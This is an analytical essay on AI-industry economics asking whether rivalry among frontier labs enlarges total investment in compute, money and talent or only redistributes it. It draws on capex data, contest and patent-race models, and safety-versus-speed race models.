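# Whether AI rivalry enlarges total investment or only divides it

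## How frontier AI is financed and what is in dispute

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time and the work of developing their successors. Only a few companies do this work, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Their main input is compute, the capacity to train and run models, which requires chips, data centers and electricity. They also need researchers, engineers and money. The input pool is the money, compute and labor available to all AI developers in a given period.

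People disagree about whether competition among frontier AI companies increases the total resources going into AI. Some hold that it only moves chips and researchers from one company to another. Others hold that it draws in money that a lone developer would never have raised, and that AI advances faster as a result. Merging all the labs into one might do little to the pace of AI if the first view is right, but could slow it a good deal if the second is.

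### Following the money

Most of the physical infrastructure is built by hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centers, chiefly Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta. Their spending on long-lived assets such as data centers, servers and power equipment is called capital expenditure, or capex. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), these four companies spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026 and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year.

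Amazon can put its profits into data centers without borrowing. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) point out in *Financing the AI boom* that big technology firms long paid for most of their investment this way and carried far less debt than other companies. But their spending has outgrown their profits. Phillips (2026) reported in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that Meta's free cash flow, the operating cash left after capital expenditure, turned negative in the third quarter of 2026.

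Additional spending on data centers comes from lenders. In July 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated that capital spending on data centers could reach about $3 trillion by 2028 and that hyperscalers' own cash could cover half of it, according to World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?* The rest has to come from bonds, private credit (loans that investment funds make directly to companies), or other outside sources. Sometimes the borrower is a separate venture that builds a data center and leases it to the hyperscaler. Meta, for example, owns 20 percent of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas expected to cost $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029.

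AI developers also raise money by selling stakes to venture capital funds and to sovereign wealth funds, which invest the savings of states. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one private round in May 2026. It raised another $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Suppliers buy stakes too. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting stock as primarily strategic business partners. When a supplier invests in a customer that commits to buying the supplier's products, this is circular financing.

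Customers who pay to use the models are another source of funding, and Anthropic's accounts show how the sources fit together. In the first half of 2026 the company had revenue of $16.3 billion, well above the $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Anthropic rents nearly all of its compute, so its own capex was only $482 million, which Tully (2026) found surprisingly low in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Tully counts about $630 billion in contracts with Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX and others, 70 percent of it non-cancellable, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised by then.

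Most of the investors' money backed promises to pay for compute later and had not yet been spent on it. These promises give cloud companies a reason to build now and something to show their own lenders. This matters for the dispute because a rival lab can cause a lot of construction while spending little on construction itself.

The money ultimately buys physical things. Aldasoro and colleagues cite a common rule of thumb that the building accounts for a quarter of a new data center's cost and the IT equipment for the other three quarters. Alphabet's split in the third quarter of 2026 was about 65 percent servers and networking gear and 35 percent data centers. Alphabet assigns its servers a useful life of six years and its data centers seven to forty years. Some of the money also goes to electricity, through long-term energy contracts, and to staff, whom developers pay partly in shares.

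Adding up announcements can count the same money more than once. Suppose Microsoft buys $10 billion of a developer's shares, the developer commits that money to renting Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft spends it on chips. The announcements would total $30 billion, but the input pool would grow by only $10 billion of chips. It is safest to count spending when the hardware is delivered.

### The two views

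On the zero-sum view, competition redistributes inputs among rivals without increasing the total. The supply of advanced chips, grid connections and experienced researchers is limited in any given year, so a new lab gets its share by outbidding the others. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) adopt this premise in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which models firms dividing scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting the same pool among more firms still raises total speed, because each firm shifts resources from safety to speed. A fixed pool is therefore not enough to show that racing leaves the timetable unchanged.

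The mobilization view holds that competition increases total AI investment by drawing in capital that would otherwise have gone elsewhere or come later. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) states that first-mover advantages drive research and development spending above the level it would reach without fierce competition. Economists model this as a contest in which rivals spend to raise their chance of winning a prize and losers do not get their spending back. A company that expects only a few survivors cannot comfortably wait to see whether AI will be profitable. Fortune (2026) reported that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, has warned that this belief is leading every major hyperscaler to make the same bet at once.

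Part of the disagreement is about time. The supply of chips hardly changes over a few months, whatever investors do, so the zero-sum view is close to right about hardware over that period. Over several years, manufacturers can build factories and utilities can build power plants, so extra money may lead to more compute.

### From extra money to extra speed

The mobilization view is a rebuttal to the zero-sum view, and to work as a claim about speed it has to get through five steps:

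1. Rivalry causes extra spending, compared with the single-developer counterfactual, meaning the spending that would have occurred had one developer led without close rivals.
2. The extra money buys real inputs, rather than raising the price of the same chips and the same engineers.
3. Those inputs reach frontier work, rather than serving customers or running unrelated business.
4. The work adds something, rather than repeating what a rival has already done behind closed doors.
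5. The spending lasts long enough to matter.

A hypothetical example shows how much of the added spending can fail to produce new frontier work. Suppose a single developer would have spent $300 billion in a year, while rivals together spend $600 billion, and the added demand raises hardware prices by 20 percent. In both cases half of the hardware goes to frontier work, but a fifth of the rivals' frontier work duplicates what another rival has done.

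| | Single developer | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | $300 billion | $600 billion |
| Hardware bought, at the single developer's prices | $300 billion | $500 billion |
| Hardware on frontier work | $150 billion | $250 billion |
| Frontier work after removing duplication | $150 billion | $200 billion |

Doubling the money has raised useful input by a third. Higher prices and duplication reduce what the rivals get from all their spending, including the $300 billion that would have been available without the rivalry, so the gain can vanish altogether. If two fifths of the rivals' frontier work were duplication, they would end up with the same $150 billion of useful input as the single developer. With any more duplication than that, they would progress more slowly than the single developer.

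More input also does not mean proportionally more speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute, so that quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace. As a formula, the pace under rivalry relative to the pace under a single developer is

(*m* × *r* × *f* × *u*)^*ε*

where *m* is the ratio of money spent, *r* the ratio of hardware bought per dollar, *f* the ratio of the shares going to frontier work, *u* the fraction of the rivals' work that is not duplication, and *ε* the exponent that turns input into pace. With the numbers above, *m* is 2, *r* is 0.83, *f* is 1 and *u* is 0.8, which multiply to 1.33. With Gan's exponent of one half, the result is 1.15. Doubling the money has made the frontier move about 15 percent faster. If that goes on for three years, the frontier ends up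 between five and six months ahead of where a single developer would have taken it. Should investors then take fright and cut spending below what a steady single developer would have kept up, the lead starts to shrink.

None of these values is an estimate, and the result could be higher for two reasons. First, rivalry may lead companies to put more of their compute into frontier work. If racing labs put in 60 percent where a single developer would put in 50, the gain in pace rises from 15 to about 26 percent. Second, better models help with AI research, so an early gain can lead to further gains. In Gan's calibration, the same compute produces research ten times as fast at the end of the period he studies as at the beginning.

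There is already some evidence that the losses are real. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) reports that US export prices for goods with high AI content have risen markedly over two years, while other export prices were flat or falling. How much of the money goes to higher prices depends on supply elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by one percent. Economists track the quantity of hardware using real spending, which adjusts for price changes. Some money also never reaches frontier AI. Nearly $28 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was outside its cloud division.

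### A race compared with what?

How much investment rivalry adds depends on what would have happened without it, and people who argue about this often assume different alternatives.

It is uncertain whether rivalry increases total investment in AI. A developer with a secure monopoly has no rival to fear and could take its time, but it also keeps all the revenue from a better model, which competitors would have to share or bid away in lower prices. *Power Couple?* (2026), a model of AI growth and investment in renewable energy, includes a comparison in which competition lowers the return to expanding AI capability relative to monopoly. Rivalry adds the fear of losing but removes some of the reward for winning, and either effect could be larger.

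A leader facing possible entrants has no close rival today but would soon have one if it slowed down. This may be the more realistic picture of a world without a race. Writers in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argue that AI knowledge leaks because competitors copy it, reverse-engineer it and distill it (train their own models on a leader's outputs). They also see few of the network effects that keep customers tied to an early leader. If they are right, a secure monopoly would be hard to hold, and a sensible leader would keep spending heavily. If this leader spent $500 billion in the invented example, at the same inflated prices the rivals pay, it would put about $208 billion of hardware into frontier work with no duplication. That is slightly more than the rivals' $200 billion, so racing would no longer produce any gain.

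The last alternative is a pooled project, run jointly by governments or by the companies themselves. They would set its budget by political or collective decision, rather than according to profit or fear of a rival lab. Gan models a similar case, in which every lab publishes its findings at once and all work from one shared frontier. No lab can get ahead, and they slow down to the pace they would have chosen jointly. But Gan assumes that total compute doubles every six months in every case, so his result concerns how labs would use their compute, not whether a pooled project could raise as much money as the rivals do. A project that governments set up to beat another country might raise more.

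Rivalry can therefore add a lot of investment compared with what a secure monopolist would spend, but almost none compared with what a threatened leader would spend. Two people who agree on every fact about the present boom can still disagree about how much racing added if they use different baselines.

### Inputs, speed and social gain

Arguments about AI competition also tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether total inputs rise, whether the frontier advances faster, and whether society is better off. Inputs can grow without advancing the frontier any faster, as in the example with heavy duplication. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the frontier speeds up with no growth in inputs.

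Gan's model illustrates how much labs could delay AI progress by changing only how they use their compute. Three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on research they take 69 months, though total compute grows just as quickly. Halving the share of compute that goes to research, from 50 to 25 percent, delays arrival only to 22.1 months, because the labs' computing capacity keeps growing. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, a delay to 69 months requires cutting research to well under 1 percent of compute. Labs in the model accept so severe a cut because Gan assumes, for illustration, that racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, against 4.1 percent under the common rule.

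Whether society gains depends on whether the benefits of earlier AI outweigh such risks and the cost of the investment. Economists define over-investment as investment above the level that would maximize total returns net of cost. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, puts it at around 50 percent in the current boom. That percentage is relative to the socially efficient level of investment. A single developer might have spent less or more than that level, so the percentage doesn't measure how much investment rivalry has added.

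## The zero-sum view: rivals divide a fixed pool

The zero-sum view is most convincing over a year or two, before new chip factories and power plants can open. A lab that raises another $10 billion today can get more chips, but mostly by outbidding another buyer.

People usually hold only part of this view. They point out that compute is scarce, or that labs take each other's customers, without claiming that competition adds nothing to total investment.

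### Chips, power and people

Labs often have to buy compute, a finite resource, before they know how much demand they will have, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026). In the same article, Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis warned that Anthropic might have to settle for lower-quality compute as OpenAI secured the premium supply. By then, the rent for one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips had risen 48 percent in two months, to $4.08 an hour, according to the technology investor Tunguz (2026). Even OpenAI was passing up projects for lack of compute, its finance chief said.

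Chips are also useless without a powered building. Tunguz quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said in October 2025 that he might have chips in inventory that he couldn't plug in.

High prices would normally increase supply, but suppliers have to worry that demand will vanish before a new factory pays for itself. According to Sequoia Capital's *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War*, suppliers will accept only so much of this risk, however hard their customers press them. The venture capital firm also calls the supply chain partly zero-sum, but it is referring to how profits are split between suppliers such as Nvidia and the cloud companies that buy from them, and it adds that everyone benefits as total AI profits grow.

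Experienced researchers are similarly scarce. Mark Zuckerberg offered some of them enormous pay packages to join Meta's AI lab, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). When a researcher moves from one lab to another for higher pay, the total number of researchers stays the same.

Epoch AI, a research group, also describes a deal that closely fits the zero-sum view. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data center with the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and part of its successor, Colossus 2. The deal moved existing chips from one lab to another without adding any. But Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for them, and xAI plans a major expansion of Colossus 2. If the rent helps pay for that expansion, the deal will eventually lead to new hardware.

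A bigger problem with the argument is that even if the world's supply of AI chips were fixed, the leading labs could all grow at once by taking compute from companies outside the race, because other people have most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. The rest ran things like advertising systems and smaller companies' models. In an interview with Dylan Patel, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumed that about a third of newly added compute goes to the labs.

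Frontier labs can't outgrow the world's total computing power indefinitely. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if the top two labs start with 20 percent of the total and both rates continue, they will have about 80 percent within five years. After that, their growth would depend on how fast the industry can make chips, and a lab that wanted to grow faster would have to take compute from another lab. The zero-sum view could therefore describe frontier labs better in 2030 than it does now, unless chip production speeds up a great deal.

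### Customers taken from a rival

Labs pay for compute partly out of sales, so when a customer switches labs, the old lab has less to spend on compute and the new one has more. Axios reported that when Anthropic capped usage at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. A lab that spends heavily to catch up may earn much of its return from the leader's existing customers. Total sales then hardly change, and customers pay for no more compute than before.

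AI labs were probably not mainly dividing a fixed pool in early 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter, according to Epoch AI, and customers also liked OpenAI's coding products. It is hard to see how labs could have taken most of that growth from each other.

Even when labs take each other's customers, their total spending can rise. Suppose two labs compete for $10 billion of sales. Each would pay something for a better chance of winning them, and if investors will lend to both, both can spend more. There is good reason to think some of this spending is wasteful for the industry, because the industry as a whole gains nothing when sales move from one lab to the other.

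### A model with a fixed pool

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues published a working paper with the National Bureau of Economic Research in May 2026 that models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed humans at a wide range of cognitive tasks. The model assumes that firms believe being first is enormously valuable, and that AGI may end in a catastrophe, which the economists call doom, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work.

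A firm that puts more of its resources into speed has a better chance of reaching AGI first. Putting more into safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) points out that firms cannot revise this choice as the race unfolds.

Splitting the industry's fixed pool among more firms raises total speed, and with it the risk of doom if AGI arrives. Speeding up gets any firm its prize sooner, but a firm with rivals also takes some of their chance of winning, so it is willing to give up more safety.

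An example with simpler rules than theirs and invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an industry has 100 units of resources, which its firms share equally. Each unit spent on speed adds 0.4 percentage points to the yearly rate at which AGI arrives. The chance that a firm's AGI is safe equals the share of its resources that it spent on safety. The first firm to build AGI takes the whole prize if it is safe, and doom leaves everyone with nothing. Firms discount the future at 5 percent a year. A firm with *r* units then chooses its speed spending *x* to maximize

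*x*(*r* − *x*) / (12.5 + *X*)

where *X* is the speed spending of all firms together, including its own, and 12.5 is the discount rate of 5 percent divided by 0.4 percent. A lone firm spends 25 of its 100 units on speed. Four firms with 25 units each spend about 11 apiece, or 45 in all. The table gives the average wait for AGI, with a second column for a pool twice as large.

| | Pool of 100 units | Pool of 200 units |
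|---|---|---|
| One firm | 10 years | 6.4 years |
| Two firms | 6.5 years | 3.4 years |
| Four firms | 5.6 years | 2.9 years |

Going from one firm to four cuts the wait by almost half with no new resources. Most of that reduction comes with the second firm, which introduces competition.

### A fixed pool is not a fixed pace

The fixed pool is an assumption of the model, not a finding about the AI industry. The model covers how firms use resources but not how they raise them, so it can't be used to determine whether a new rival would bring in new investors. Other researchers assume that competition enlarges the pool. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) multiplies research effort by 1.2 in a scenario of global competition, to represent the extra resources that rivalry mobilizes, and AGI arrives sooner there than in its other scenarios. The 1.2 is also an assumption, not a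 measurement. In Gan's model, each lab keeps its own compute as more labs join, instead of sharing a fixed total.

The same chips imply the same timetable only if rivals use them just as a single developer would. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals use them differently, so merging all the labs would slow AI development even if the merged lab kept every chip and researcher.

Fast progress during a race does not by itself show that the race has drawn in new resources, because labs may be using the same resources differently. Progress can also slow while the pool stays the same size. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too.

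How much this matters depends on how much a lone developer would have spent on safety. In the example above, it spends three quarters of its resources on safety, so competition can shift a lot into speed. Suppose instead that a lone developer would spend 20 percent on safety and that competition cuts this to 5 percent. Resources for speed then rise from 80 to 95 percent of the pool, an increase of about a fifth. If pace rises with the square root of those resources, AI moves only about 9 percent faster. If the lone developer would have spent just 5 percent on safety, competition can shift almost nothing into speed.

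Real labs also use a large share of their compute for a third purpose, serving customers. A lab in a race might take compute away from customers to train its next AI model sooner, but it might equally need more compute for customers to keep them from leaving for a rival. A theoretical model that includes only speed and safety can't show which is more likely.

Models also disagree about whether adding firms makes a race more intense. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), one of the same three economists, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and additional ones make the players less reckless. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can make firms release AI too early, but can also make them hold back to learn from a rival's experiments. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that each of two firms advances at the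 same constant speed until it decides to stop, so a rival cannot make the technology arrive sooner. Competition affects only how far the firms go, which is at least as far as a monopolist would.

Whether splitting a fixed pool speeds up AI therefore depends on how the race works. A speedup is plausible where being first is worth a lot and firms can trade safety for speed, but less plausible where a firm can profit by letting someone else go first.

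### If the pool can grow

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when each firm has more resources, AGI always arrives sooner on average, however many firms there are. In the example, doubling the pool cuts the wait from 10 years to 6.4 for a single firm, and from 5.6 years to 2.9 for four firms.

Suppose competition both splits the industry and enlarges the pool. Splitting the original pool brings AGI forward, and enlarging it brings AGI forward further because each firm has more to spend. In this model, the mobilization view has to explain only the part of the acceleration from racing that new resources add.

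Even if rivalry drove away some investors and shrank the pool somewhat, it could still speed up AI while reducing safety. In the example, four firms would need only 55 units in total to match the pace of a lone firm with 100.

Extra resources have a less predictable effect on safety. When there are few firms, each expects to gain from building AGI, and extra resources lower the risk of doom. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources raise that risk. Building AGI now has a negative expected value even for the firm that gets there first, but UChicago Harris quotes Dziuda as saying that firms keep racing "because other firms are racing."

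For example, suppose that safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the losers, and that doom is worth −200 to every firm. If any firm's AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing doom, winning is worth 60 minus 80, or −20, and losing to a rival is worth −80. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but each is 60 better off winning than losing. So even if the leaders of AI companies are gloomy about AGI, they might still spend new resources on it.

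Resources here are chips, power and people, not dollars. If extra money only raises the price of chips, the pool in the model does not grow, and any acceleration has to come from how labs use the chips they have.

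## The mobilization view: rivalry raises total spending

On the mobilization view, competition increases total investment in AI. Established technology companies might spend more because they fear losing their business. Investors who can't buy into the leading lab might fund another one, and suppliers might build more factories because they have several customers instead of one.

### Spending to avoid displacement

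David Cahn argued in 2024 that competition was making companies build much faster than they otherwise would. In Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, he asks readers to imagine controlling the world's only AI company and knowing that AI will matter as much as the internet. Cahn thinks they would wait for some revenue, see how liquid cooling performed, and build power plants in the right places before building data centers. They would not commit to several years of construction at once, because newer models and chips might need different buildings.

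In Cahn's view, the big cloud companies can't put off spending because they have a cloud market of about $250 billion to defend. When either Microsoft or Amazon spends more, the other has a reason to match it. Waiting is also risky when land, power and construction workers are scarce: "If you don't acquire land, power and labor now, someone else will." Smaller companies fear they will never get another chance. Cahn suggests that even overbuilding may be rational for the big cloud companies, since few others can survive the write-offs.

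The zero-sum and mobilization views overlap when companies compete for land. Buying land ahead of a rival creates no new land, but fear of losing it can lead a company to raise money it would not have raised otherwise.

Cahn also describes the disagreement over capex as "a debate about speed, not about magnitude." A lone company might eventually build just as much. If it would have spent $1 trillion over ten years and rivals together spend the same amount in five, rivalry doubles yearly spending for the first five years but adds nothing over the decade. The lone company would also get better chips for its money, because it would buy more of them later. Rivalry could still bring AI sooner, but measuring its effect from the first five years would greatly overstate how much money it added.

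Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, describes a strategic trap in which investing heavily is each large firm's best choice whatever the others do. For example, suppose two firms compete in a market that will bring in $300 billion, and each can build slowly for $50 billion or quickly for $100 billion. If they build at the same pace, they split the market evenly, but a fast builder takes $230 billion of it from a slow one. Against a slow rival, a firm makes $130 billion by building quickly and $100 billion by building slowly. Against a fast rival, it makes $50 billion by building quickly and $20 billion by building slowly. So both build quickly, and total spending doubles although the market is no bigger.

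The trap works only if customers are quite willing to switch. If building quickly won a firm only $30 billion in extra sales, those sales would not cover the extra $50 billion of construction, and both firms would build slowly.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that big technology companies would at some point be "willing to go all out, each investing many hundreds of billions," according to extracts in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). The four largest hyperscalers now expect to spend an average of about $180 billion each in 2026 alone, so the prediction looks about right if it covers several years. But this does not show that rivalry caused the spending, because a company might be just as willing to go all out if it expected AI to be enormously profitable.

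### Funding a challenger

A lone developer raises only as much outside money as it wants. An investor who arrives too late can buy shares from an existing shareholder, but that money goes to the seller rather than into compute. If the investor funds a new lab instead, the money can pay for chips and salaries.

Cloud companies and chip makers have further reasons to fund challengers. If the leading lab runs on a competitor's servers, a cloud company needs another lab as a customer for its own. A chip maker would rather have several big customers than depend on one. Both use circular financing to fund AI labs and neoclouds (smaller companies that rent out AI chips), according to the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*.

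Funding a challenger increases total investment only if the leader would not have raised and spent the same money. Someone who puts $5 billion into a challenger might otherwise have bought new shares in the leader, in which case competition would change only who receives the money. That objection is weaker when the leader already has more cash than it can use. Anthropic still had most of the money it had raised, so another $5 billion would probably not have changed what it built this year.

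A leader's investment can also discourage investors from funding its challengers. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) examines whether extra investment by the leader in a race makes the trailing side's efforts more or less effective. In a race for an ambitious technology, such as the one between the rocket companies SpaceX and Blue Origin, the paper predicts that more investment by the leader will make the trailing firm's fundraising less effective. The opposite can happen when the trailing firm can build on the leader's work, for example because both use open standards.

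In AI, a leader's spending could either discourage or encourage investment in its challengers. A huge new data center might convince investors that no one can catch the leader, and the money challengers then fail to raise would offset part of what the leader spent. But if knowledge leaks as easily as argued in Lawfare, the leader's research also makes it cheaper to catch up, so a challenger looks like a better investment.

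### Suppliers with several customers

Suppliers hesitate to build factories because demand may disappear. Cahn's later essay on the supply chain describes the big technology companies as taking on as much of this risk as they can, which leads suppliers to expand. The technology companies can take on the risk by promising to buy, and several companies together can promise to buy more than one could alone.

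Having several possible customers also makes a supplier less likely to build a factory whose output it can't sell. Suppose a supplier will build only if it has at least an 80 percent chance of selling the output, and each customer has a 70 percent chance of wanting it. The supplier would not build for one customer, but with three customers whose needs are unrelated, the chance that at least one wants the output is about 97 percent, so it would build.

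But AI companies' needs are closely related. If AI turns out to earn little, all three customers may cancel together, so the chance of a sale is not much better than 70 percent. Having several customers protects a supplier well if one lab falls behind another, but poorly if the whole industry slumps.

A single developer, if large enough, could also give suppliers the guarantees they want, but it would have less reason to. When a company that buys most of the world's AI chips orders more, it pushes up the price of every chip it buys, so it keeps its costs down by ordering fewer. Companies that each buy a small share affect the price much less, so they have less reason to limit their orders.

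### The contest formula

Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* sets out economists' basic model of how much rivals will spend to win a prize. In the best-known version, which Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, as if each dollar bought a lottery ticket, and no firm gets its money back. Fudenberg and Koh use a similar formula in their main example of an AI race, but there it determines how firms share the prize rather than who wins all of it.

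A firm keeps spending until one more dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *n* the number of equal rivals and *X* their total spending. Each firm already holds 1/*n* of the tickets, so an extra dollar raises its chance of winning by (1 − 1/*n*)/*X*. Multiplying this by *V* and setting the result equal to one dollar gives

*X* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*

With a prize of $100 billion, the results are:

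| Rivals | Each firm spends | Total spending | Each firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | $25 billion | $50 billion | $25 billion |
| Three | $22 billion | $67 billion | $11 billion |
| Six | $14 billion | $83 billion | $3 billion |

In this model, each firm spends less as rivals join, but total spending rises. The third firm adds about $17 billion, and the next three together add about the same amount. Going from five firms to six therefore changes total spending little, but a merger of two firms into one would change it a lot.

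For one firm, the formula gives zero spending, because a lone firm wins the prize however little it spends. This is a misleading description of a lone AI developer, because the formula covers only spending that improves a firm's chance of beating others. A lone developer would still need data centers to serve its customers, and would still have reason to build better models if customers would pay more for them.

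Suppose a lone firm would invest $40 billion to serve its market. If data centers built for customers also help a firm beat its rivals, two rivals might spend the formula's $50 billion in all, $10 billion more than the lone firm. If the $50 billion spent to beat rivals is in addition to the $40 billion, they would spend $90 billion. A second firm could therefore raise total spending by anywhere from $10 billion to $50 billion. The formula doesn't show where in that range the increase would fall, and economists disagree about how much a monopolist would invest.

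Other changes to the assumptions move the total a lot:

- Money may have only a weak effect on who wins. If a firm's chance depends on the square root of its spending, every total in the table halves.
- More rivals may shrink the prize. Cahn expects competition among the cloud companies to lower prices for startups that build on AI models. If going from two rivals to six cut the prize from $100 billion to $60 billion, total spending would stay at $50 billion.
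- Rivals may see each other's spending before they choose their own. Three firms that choose one after another spend about $79 billion in total, according to *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018). That is more than four firms would spend if they all chose at once.
- The race may have many rounds. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) describes a contest with repeated rounds, each of which gives the incumbent a large head start. The rivals use up the entire value of the prize.

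The last two fit AI fairly well. Hyperscalers publish their capex every quarter, and each generation of models starts a new round of competition. The second could have a strong opposite effect, since price cuts reach customers quickly. In laboratory experiments on Tullock's contest, people usually spend more than the formula predicts, which suggests that real companies might too.

### Patent races

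The contest formula accounts for money but not time. In the late 1970s, economists began to model patent races, in which spending more brings the invention sooner and the first firm to succeed takes everything.

In Loury (1979), *Market Structure and Innovation*, each firm pays for its research up front, and the amount it pays determines its chance per year of making the invention if nobody has made it yet. Adding rivals leads each firm to spend less, but the invention still comes sooner on average because more firms are trying.

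A year later, Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed the model so that firms pay a fixed cost at the start and then a running cost every year until one of them succeeds. With this change, each firm spends more as rivals join.

The two models are easy to compare side by side. Let *h* be a firm's success rate, *a* its rivals' combined success rate, *r* the discount rate and *x* its spending. Leaving out Lee and Wilde's fixed cost, which does not affect how fast firms choose to go, a firm's expected profit is

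Loury: *Vh*/(*a* + *h* + *r*) − *x*

Lee and Wilde: (*Vh* − *x*)/(*a* + *h* + *r*)

Adding rivals increases *a*. In Loury's model, this lowers the expected reward but doesn't change the cost, because the firm pays in full before it learns who won. In Lee and Wilde's model, it also lowers the expected cost, because the race ends sooner and a firm that raises its yearly budget expects to pay the higher amount for less time.

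Rivals also give a firm a reason to hurry in both models. A lone firm that speeds up only gets the prize sooner, while a firm with rivals also becomes more likely to win it. In Lee and Wilde's model, this incentive outweighs the smaller expected reward that comes with more rivals. In Loury's, the smaller reward outweighs the incentive when another firm joins two or more. A lone firm that gains its first rival may spend less in Loury's model, or may spend more if it was already likely to succeed soon.

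The next table uses invented numbers to show the difference. The prize is $100 billion, the discount rate is 10 percent, and a firm's success rate rises with the square root of its spending. In each model, a lone firm takes ten years on average to succeed.

| Firms | Loury: each firm pays up front | Loury: average wait | Lee and Wilde: each firm pays per year | Lee and Wilde: average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
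| One | $12.5 billion | 10 years | $3.3 billion | 10 years |
| Two | $11.0 billion | 5.3 years | $4.6 billion | 4.2 years |
| Four | $7.7 billion | 3.2 years | $5.8 billion | 1.9 years |

Total spending rises with the number of firms in both halves of the table. Under Loury's assumption, it goes from $12.5 billion with one firm to about $31 billion with four. Under Lee and Wilde's, four firms together spend seven times as much per year as a lone firm, but one of them succeeds much sooner, so their total spending is only about a third higher, $44 billion against $33 billion. A race can therefore raise annual spending far more than it raises total spending.

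Higher spending also explains only part of the shorter wait. If one firm in Loury's model spent the four firms' combined $31 billion, it would still wait 6.4 years, twice as long as they do. The rest of the gain comes from splitting the money among four separate efforts, because each gets more out of its first dollars than its last. This is realistic if labs try different ideas, but much of this gain disappears if they mostly repeat each other's work in secret.

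AI spending mixes the two kinds of cost. A lab can cut its payroll or use less electricity if a rival wins, as in Lee and Wilde's model. It can't easily get out of a data center it has built or a non-cancellable compute contract like most of Anthropic's. That makes AI look more like Loury's model, in which a new rival leads each existing firm to spend less. But the fit is loose, because no single invention ends the AI race, and a losing lab can rent its data center to the winner, as xAI has done with Colossus 1.

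Both models also leave out the advantage of having started earlier. Doraszelski (2003) calls them memoryless because what a firm has learned from past research has no effect on its chances today. Gilbert's *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006) surveys models in which knowledge builds up. In some of them, firms compete hard while they are close together, but a firm that falls far enough behind gives up, and new firms that start far behind do not affect the leader's pace. In Doraszelski's simulations, by contrast, a leader can ease off and rely on what it already knows while a follower spends more to catch up.

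Total spending may therefore depend more on how close the rivals are than on how many there are. Two labs that keep overtaking each other could raise spending more than ten labs, nine of which are years behind.

### The BIS estimate

*The AI investment race*, a July 2026 paper by the BIS economist Rungcharoenkitkul, applies contest theory to the present boom. In its model, firms compete for a few dominant positions that bring in most of the revenue. They commit money early to get a head start and finance part of the spending with debt and circular stakes in one another.

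When one firm adds a data center, some of its new revenue would otherwise have gone to rivals. The firm counts this as a gain, but for the industry it is only a transfer. Since every firm makes the same calculation, together they build more than the technology's total returns justify.

Rungcharoenkitkul chose the model's numbers to match company accounts and disclosed deals. In the conservative baseline, investment is an estimated 1.5 times the efficient level. It rises to about three times the efficient level when demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract fewer extra purchases.

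Rivalry should produce more excess investment when customers respond weakly to lower prices. Suppose four equal firms share $100 billion of revenue in proportion to their capacity. One of them can spend $7 billion to raise the industry's capacity by 10 percent, which would increase its own share to about 32 percent. If customers respond strongly to lower prices, total revenue might rise to $108 billion. The firm would gain about $9 billion of revenue and the industry $8 billion, both more than the expansion cost. If customers respond weakly, total revenue might rise only to $102 billion. The firm would still gain more than $7 billion, so it would build, but the industry would have spent $7 billion to earn an extra $2 billion.

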